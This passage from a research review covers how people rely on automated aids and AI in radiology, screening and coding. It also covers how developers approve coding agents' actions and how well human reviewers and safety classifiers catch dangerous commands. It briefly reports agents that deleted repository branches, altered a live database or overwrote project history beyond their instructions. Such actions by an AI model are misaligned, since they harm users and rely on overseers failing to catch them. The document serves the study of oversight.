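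*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest experiment in this series, which varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 people. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task. They thus did not rely on the aid more when it was more reliable or when they needed it more.

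### Shifting the criterion by too little

The dot experiments suggest that people move their criterion, c, towards the aid's answer. This is the right direction, but they move it too little.

| Aid's answer | Participants' criterion | Ideal criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| No target | +0.60 | +1.19 |

Participants shifted about half as far as they should have, an amount that would have been right for an aid that was correct about 78% of the time.

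The dot data can be explained equally well by a different strategy, in which people might follow the aid on some trials and ignore it on others, whatever they see in the image. Someone who shifts their criterion overrides the aid only when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random also overrides it without good reason. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the criterion account partly because random deferring could explain the data only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly between never and always, which seemed unlikely. But *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested both accounts on a task with numerical readings, and a mixture of the two fitted best.

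Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found little support for the idea that people rely too little on aids because they are overconfident. They had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones by the length of bars in a picture. Working alone, the students had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. They then worked with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. The last column of the table shows the sensitivity they could have reached by making the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answers, assuming their errors were independent of the aid's.

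| | Aid alone | Student with aid, no feedback | Student with aid and feedback | Best possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Poor aid | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Feedback after each decision helped students use the good aid, but they still did no better than the aid alone. Students who were more confident after working alone used the aid no less than others. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied more on its all-clears.

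Students did worse with the poor aid than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that they gave the aid too much weight, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the students shifted their criterion by 0.2 to 0.6 on average and the ideal shift was about 0.5. They also seem to have judged the bars less well than before. Perhaps they looked less carefully once they had help, or they may have been tired, since they judged 200 pictures with the aid and only 60 without it in the main test. Measuring only how often people agree with an AI would not reveal this decline in their own judgment.

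Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate, and feel they should both use its advice and contribute something themselves. This could explain why students used a poor aid at all and overruled a good one. They point to a study of advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, and novices took no more than 40% of the advice they received. The idea is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

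These participants used an aid for about an hour or less, but professionals may learn to give an AI more weight over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

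Rejecting fewer of the AI's findings isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of them are wrong. The radiologists may have learned that the AI deserved more weight, or they may have stopped examining its findings closely, and agreement rates would look the same either way.

### Underusing an AI while following its errors

Evidence that people under-rely on AI is compatible with evidence of automation bias, because the same person can show both patterns in one session. People underuse a good AI mostly on the many items where it is right, whereas researchers look for automation bias on the few where it is wrong.

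Suppose the person with a d′ of 1.5 judges 1,000 items, half of them targets, with help from an AI that gives only yes-or-no answers. The AI is right on 933 items and wrong on 67, and its errors are independent of the person's. Like the participants in the dot task, the person moves their criterion only half as far as they should.

| | Errors on the 933 items where the AI is right | Errors on the 67 items where the AI is wrong | All errors |
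|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 211 | 15 | 226 |
| AI alone | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Person with AI, half the ideal shift | 48 | 37 | 85 |
| Person with AI, ideal shift | 6 | 56 | 62 |

Overall, this person under-relies on the AI. They overrule it 48 times when it is right and only 30 times when it is wrong, so they make 18 more errors than the AI would alone. But on the 67 items where the AI is wrong, their accuracy falls from 77% without the AI to 45% with it. This drop of 32 percentage points matches what Taib and colleagues found for breast-screening readers on cancers the AI missed.

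The ideal user does worse on those 67 items, making 56 errors by following the AI instead of 37, but more than makes up for it on the other 933. The example doesn't mean Taib's readers were underusing their AI, because their AI was wrong far more often.

The example also shows why simply telling people to trust an AI more, or less, can have mixed results. More trust would move this person towards the ideal shift and cut their errors from 85 to 62, but 19 more of the AI's mistakes would get through. That could do more harm overall if those mistakes are worse than the ones the person adds. With half the ideal shift, the person corrects 30 of the AI's errors and adds 48, so the pair is still better than the AI alone if a corrected error matters more than 1.6 times as much as an added one. This might be so if the AI sometimes misses a large tumour that any radiologist would see, while the radiologist's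 mistaken overrides mostly lead to a harmless second scan.

### Whether people with AI outperform AI alone

People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI.

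The same researchers found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the human-AI pair gained 0.46 where the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

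Under-reliance would produce this pattern. A person who gives too little weight to a less accurate AI still gets some benefit, but doing the same with a much more accurate AI makes the results much worse than they could be. As AI improves, it becomes more accurate than people at more tasks, so under-reliance should do more harm.

The averages cover different kinds of work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that pairs in the 2024 analysis lost accuracy on decisions but gained when they created content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect. Monitoring consists of decisions, so the result for decisions is probably more relevant. However, the 2026 analysis left out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, including many alarms.

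The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the pair. If the person and AI are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any experiment, and the pair is then compared with that lucky score. This can't explain large gaps, but it could show a small loss where there is none. After Vaccaro and colleagues excluded outliers, the average loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations.

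Two tests with radiologists show how much results can differ. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists assessed brain scans with and without an AI that was much better than they were. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists gave mammograms BI-RADS ratings. The brain-scan scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. The mammogram scores are macro-F1, which combines, for each category, the share of cases a reader finds and the share of the reader's labels that are right.

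| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 69.8% | 82.4% | 74.3% |
| Mammograms, 6–10 years' experience | 46.1% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| Mammograms, over 10 years' experience | 51.1% | 52.9% | 55.0% |

With brain scans, the AI's advice closed only about a third of the gap between the radiologists' performance and its own. When the researchers instead gave the AI the radiologists' input, its score rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. If that small gain is real, the radiologists had information the AI lacked, and the AI combined the two opinions better than they did.

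The mammogram readers did better with the AI than the AI did alone. Without help, the most experienced group was nearly as good as the AI, and the benchmark predicts that pairing helps most in that situation. The benchmark doesn't explain why the less experienced group ended up ahead of them, but with only six readers, that difference could easily be chance.

People also seem to gain more from AI when they judge their own accuracy well. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists were on average only about half a percentage point more accurate with AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their results gained more. People who know when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to let the AI decide.

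### Screening trials

The best evidence from everyday practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

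*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without significantly increasing false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which cover cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that reducing radiologists' work didn't lead to many more missed cancers.

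These results show that people can gain a lot from AI in practice, even if they give its suggestions too little weight. The trial had no group with AI alone, so the results don't show whether radiologists improved on the AI. Some of the benefit may also have come from how the AI divided the work. It sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists, which it can do well even if the radiologists give its marks the wrong weight. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

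*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore couldn't influence the first readings, and no radiologist could dismiss its alerts alone. The group still had to decide how much weight to give each alert.

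## Approving the actions of AI agents

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Software settings determine which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval, and the developer usually decides alone whether to approve them.

### How an agent asks for permission

In manual mode, an agent stops at each action that its settings don't already allow and waits for the developer's answer.

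The targets are actions that the developer wouldn't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's own records. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. Another tried to alter the structure of a live database. A third, asked by a user to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

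Dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for outside customers are irreversible, including ordinary ones such as emailing a customer. If one approval request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 100 a day will see a dangerous one about once every 10 working days.

Developers have to answer approval requests while working on something else. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote one who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

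Many developers reduce the number of permission requests they get. According to Anthropic, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node.js script, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off altogether.

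### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier report. The company attributes such rates largely to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

But a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who judges danger perfectly approves 99.9% of requests, compared with 100% for one who never reads them. Users who refuse 3% turn down 30 requests in 1,000, so they must refuse most of those for reasons other than danger. The overall approval rate is therefore almost useless for predicting whether they would refuse the dangerous one.

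Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task. This shows that they are willing to push back, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands, because a plan may contain more to object to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 65% of developers said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command. A misunderstanding is often visible in a plan, but a single command may look reasonable even if the whole approach is wrong.

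Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Approving routine commands quickly can be a sensible way to save attention for these requests, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine at a glance.

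Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

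Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more hastily. The developers were describing their own habits, so those who knew about the risks may also have been more willing to admit lapses.

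A developer who reads every approval request may still be unable to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, with little explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, although its effect depends on what is in the script. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Closer attention would have helped little with the uninformative prompts.

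### An experiment with dangerous commands

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous action. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

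Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%).

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but the number of prompts may matter more here than elapsed time.

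The experiment tested each person once, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 5%, however long they have worked. If 60% of the testers given a dangerous command early are careful, the early refusal rate is 17%. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%, even though nobody has become less attentive. Showing each tester two dangerous commands, one early and one late, would help distinguish a decline in attention from a difference between testers, though the first command might make them more careful afterward.

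The 13.6% figure may also be too low for developers at work. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had little reason to fear a mistake. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. At work, a harmful action can be harder to recognise.

Anthropic also didn't report how often these testers refused harmless commands, so the 13.6% alone can't show whether they failed to recognise danger, were reluctant to refuse or didn't read the prompt. A bolder warning might get people to read the prompt, but those who don't understand shell commands need an explanation of what the command will do.

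### What people add to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. The other numbers in the table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught six of those, or 5%. Requiring commands to pass both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Six is a small count, but even if the true share were 11%, near the top of the plausible range, the total would reach only about 90%.

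If people's errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the commands it missed, or about 16. They caught fewer than half that many, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two confusing ones could account for much of the overlap between people's errors and the classifier's.

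These figures don't measure how well people would do as a second check in practice. Someone who knows that a classifier has already approved an action might look even less closely. But if the classifier handled the routine requests, the person would review far fewer and might stay closer to the 17% of a fresh tester, or do better.

Developers also have information that the testers lacked, because they know what they meant to ask for. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic gave the classifier 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's history. The user knows at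 once that they didn't mean this. A tester in someone else's codebase lacks that knowledge, so the experiment may understate what an attentive developer can add.

Evidence from real sessions also favours the classifier, though it is less direct. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

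But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look worse. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode prevents no harm.

Anthropic, which sells the product and ran the comparison, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than leave everything to the classifier. The experiment is compatible with that advice because it tested people who had to pick out one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is much harder than reviewing only the few requests that affect a live database.

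### Checks that couldn't reveal the error

A permission prompt shows the developer the command, but when an agent hands over finished code, the developer has to work out what might be wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how 36 people do this. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

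Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). A count of how far each attempt got shows that they seldom accepted the code without looking at it.

| What the participant did | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific that could go wrong in this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
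| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by reading and editing the code directly.

The largest loss came between the first two rows. In 23 attempts, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily have revealed this error, and testing a cancelled charge could not have revealed it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

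The participants opened the code, ran it and asked questions, so an eye tracker, a click log or a manager counting their checks would not have detected complacency. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, participants also rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time was a better guide to whether people resolved the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they did and 5.8 on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

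A visible failure may have made people more vigilant, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people had the second sequence and some defects were much harder to find than others.

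A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, probably more than a developer would expect from a good agent, so people at work may have less reason to check for defects than the participants did. But they may also care more about the result. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort.

### When asking about less is safer

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, extra requests can do harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a human reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many reviews they have already done:

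r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
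|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The expected benefit of asking a reviewer to approve one more action is the chance that the action is dangerous, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it. But the extra request also makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable on each later review, until their reliability reaches the floor of 20%. If four dangerous actions are still to come before then, the reviewer will miss an average of 0.08 more of them. A reviewer who is still 80% reliable should therefore see the extra action only if it has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

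Asking the reviewer about fewer actions is safer only if the guard's scores separate safer actions from riskier ones, so that the actions left out are mostly harmless. If the scores were random, reviewing more actions would always catch more dangerous ones in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while every unreviewed action gets through.

Turan says that the simulation assumes fatigue and doesn't measure it. The real curve could be quite different. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. It is also hard to say which actions are safe. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers, the cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87.

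An experiment shows that reducing the number of approval requests doesn't automatically improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second had an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

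The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. People who decided on every action blocked about 60%, and the group with the automated reviewer blocked about 54%. Most people with rules had chosen "ask" for most of them, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133.

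This doesn't refute Turan's model, since 18 requests would not tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The groups also differed in more than the number of requests, so Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they felt protected because they had set the rules.

The group that decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% compared with 13.6%. The prevalence effect may explain part of this, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted. The day was also short, and participants judged everyday actions rather than shell commands.

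### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than reviewer fatigue: "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's actions has to understand its plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what each step might cause, while also doing their own work. The agent produces more material than they can read, and because it does the work, they get less practice at the skills they need to judge it.

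Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer less careful.

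People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way.

Parts of the argument have good support. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of developers thought agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Dissanayake's results suggest that programming skill helps people find silent defects, so people who lost skill would probably miss more of them. But people in that study who often used agents found no fewer defects than those who seldom did. With 36 participants, this is weak evidence against a loss of skill, and it can't show how one person's skill changes over several years. The feedback loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential risk.

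In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but watch for moments when they need to step in instead of approving each step.

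The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes, less favourably, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still let more than nine turns in ten proceed without intervening.

The rise in interruptions might not mean that people intervene more overall. A user who approves each step can refuse a command when the prompt appears, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. If users refuse 3% of prompts and each turn contains three, they will refuse something in about 9% of turns without interrupting. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. The most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too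 much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

Still, the figures suggest that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention. Interrupting works well when an agent goes in the wrong direction over several minutes, because the user can see it happening and can undo most of the work. It offers much less protection against a command that deletes a database in under a second, which a person can stop only before it runs.

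## Measures that keep people checking

People stop checking for different reasons, so no single measure can keep them checking. A break can restore attention that has faded during a monitoring shift, but it won't help a radiologist who saw the tumour and deferred to the AI. Measures can change what the operator sees and when, or they can change training, staffing or the division of work.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

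One possible remedy for automation bias is to withhold the AI's suggestion until the person has made a judgement. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* with six breast radiologists, who each read 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. In half of the altered readings, the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, and in the other half they gave their own rating before seeing it.

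When the AI's wrong rating came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they judged the case first, they changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong rating anyway, whereas the second includes only those in which the radiologist dropped a correct rating, probably because of the AI. Judging first may therefore have protected the radiologists even less than the small difference suggests.

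When radiologists record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, a hospital can count how often the AI changes a correct one. Pesapane and colleagues recommend keeping such a record and teaching from cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. The main drawback is that reading takes longer, because the AI can no longer speed up the first reading. The method also suits only items that wait for a decision, since a nurse can't give an opinion on an alarm before it sounds.

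The ScreenTrustCAD trial hid the AI's result from both of the first readers, so the AI saved them no work.

### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how strong the AI's evidence is, for example "warning" instead of "danger". It is meant to prevent the cry-wolf effect.

In the earlier example of one detector with two thresholds, the low threshold added 20 true alerts and about 1,600 false ones. A graded alert can use both thresholds. About 18% of the "danger" alerts would be true, but only about 1% of the "warnings". Operators could respond to every "danger" alert and check the warnings when they had time, but if they never had time, they would miss the 20 extra targets.

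*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) tested graded alerts in a simulated subway baggage check. Participants used a two-level alert ("danger" or "safe") and a four-level one, with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With the two-level alert, their sensitivity (d′) rose steadily as the detector improved. With the four-level alert, it rose when detector accuracy went from 70% to 80%, then fell at 90%. The researchers suggest that graded alerts help people overrule a mediocre detector, but add unnecessary decisions when the detector is nearly always right.

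That is plausible, but each level of reliability was tested on a separate group of only six people. One or two weak performers in the 90% group could have lowered its score, though they would probably have done badly with both alerts. Dangerous items also appeared in 30% of the bags, so a plain alert was far more believable than it would be at a real checkpoint, where grades may be more useful. However, the people who judged coloured dots in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments gained nothing from seeing how strong the aid's evidence was.

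Alerts could also depend on what the operator has already noticed. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) trained software to highlight readings from four delivery drones. The software lost points when a simulated operator had an outdated picture of the drones and for every highlight, so it learned to highlight sparingly. This might reduce alarm fatigue, but no real operator has tried the software yet, and it sometimes failed to highlight a critical event.

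### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help the operator notice when a suggestion is wrong. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, the radiologists later reread the mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

| Altered cases | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rating that came first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
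| Changed a correct rating to a wrong one | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Followed a wrong rating that came first, least experienced readers | 41.7% | 20.0% |

The heatmaps seem to have halved the bias, but the order of the sessions could also explain the drop. Everyone read without AI first, then with the AI's ratings, and finally with heatmaps. By the last session they had read the same images twice and may have learned to doubt the AI. The researchers' adjusted estimate is also smaller than the raw drop from 36% to 18%, since an odds ratio of 0.56 would lower a rate of 36% to only about 24%. The result for the least experienced readers comes from just two people.

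The way the researchers made the errors may matter even more. They changed the AI's rating but left its analysis of the image unchanged. If the heatmaps came from the original analysis, they could have clashed with the altered rating and revealed the error. When an AI really misreads an image, its heatmap highlights the features that led to the mistake, and those may look convincing.

Six readers are too few to settle this, but much larger experiments are possible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes one in which 572 clinicians judged short written cases with X-rays.

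The evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often don't make decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

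Romeo and Conti find that people are less complacent about wrong suggestions when they put more effort into verifying them, and they recommend explanations that prompt people to check for themselves. A heatmap could do this by marking a spot for the radiologist to examine. But in the Ohio State experiment, annotations of the relevant patient data didn't offset a misleading prediction. A hospital could test showing the annotations first and the prediction only on request. This would slow decisions, and people might still examine only the evidence the AI had selected.

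### Warnings about AI error

Warnings are very easy to add, and they target automation bias by reminding people that a suggestion may be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested them on an invented medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type, in which the majority was only 60%.

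| Errors on samples where the AI was wrong | Participants | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 175 | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 2: general warning about errors and bias | 198 | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 3: same general warning | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning made a clear difference in the second experiment but almost none in the third, though the procedure was nearly the same. In the third experiment, the group without AI had also read the warning. They made errors on only 4% of these samples, so the task was easy and the AI caused most of the other groups' errors. Over all 60 samples, people with the AI averaged about four errors, and people without it averaged about two.

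Vicente and Matute also conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. In the first experiment, a third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and they made errors on 20% of the samples where the AI was wrong. This error rate was between those of the other two groups, but it did not differ significantly from the 13% rate in the group that read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong.

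The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. In the third experiment, participants went on to classify samples with the AI switched off. Those who had received no warning still misclassified 24% of the samples of the type that the AI had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

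Participants already knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it said they had noticed errors, with or without a warning. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But people can't work out which suggestions to reject just from knowing how often an AI is wrong. A more specific warning, such as "often wrong when the colours are nearly balanced", would have shown them which suggestions to check, but the experiments didn't test one.

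### Early mistakes, extra work and bonuses

An employer might instead show people the AI's mistakes at the start, or pay them for accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested both measures, as well as the effect of making it more work to disagree with the AI. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors.

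Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no detectable difference to how workers judged the other seven, four of which were wrong. By contrast, in the experiment by Weibull and colleagues, a single false warning at the start had a large effect on drivers. The drivers needed the system's record to judge whether an emergency vehicle was coming, whereas the workers could check every figure against the table in front of them. Early mistakes may therefore matter most when the operator can't easily check the AI.

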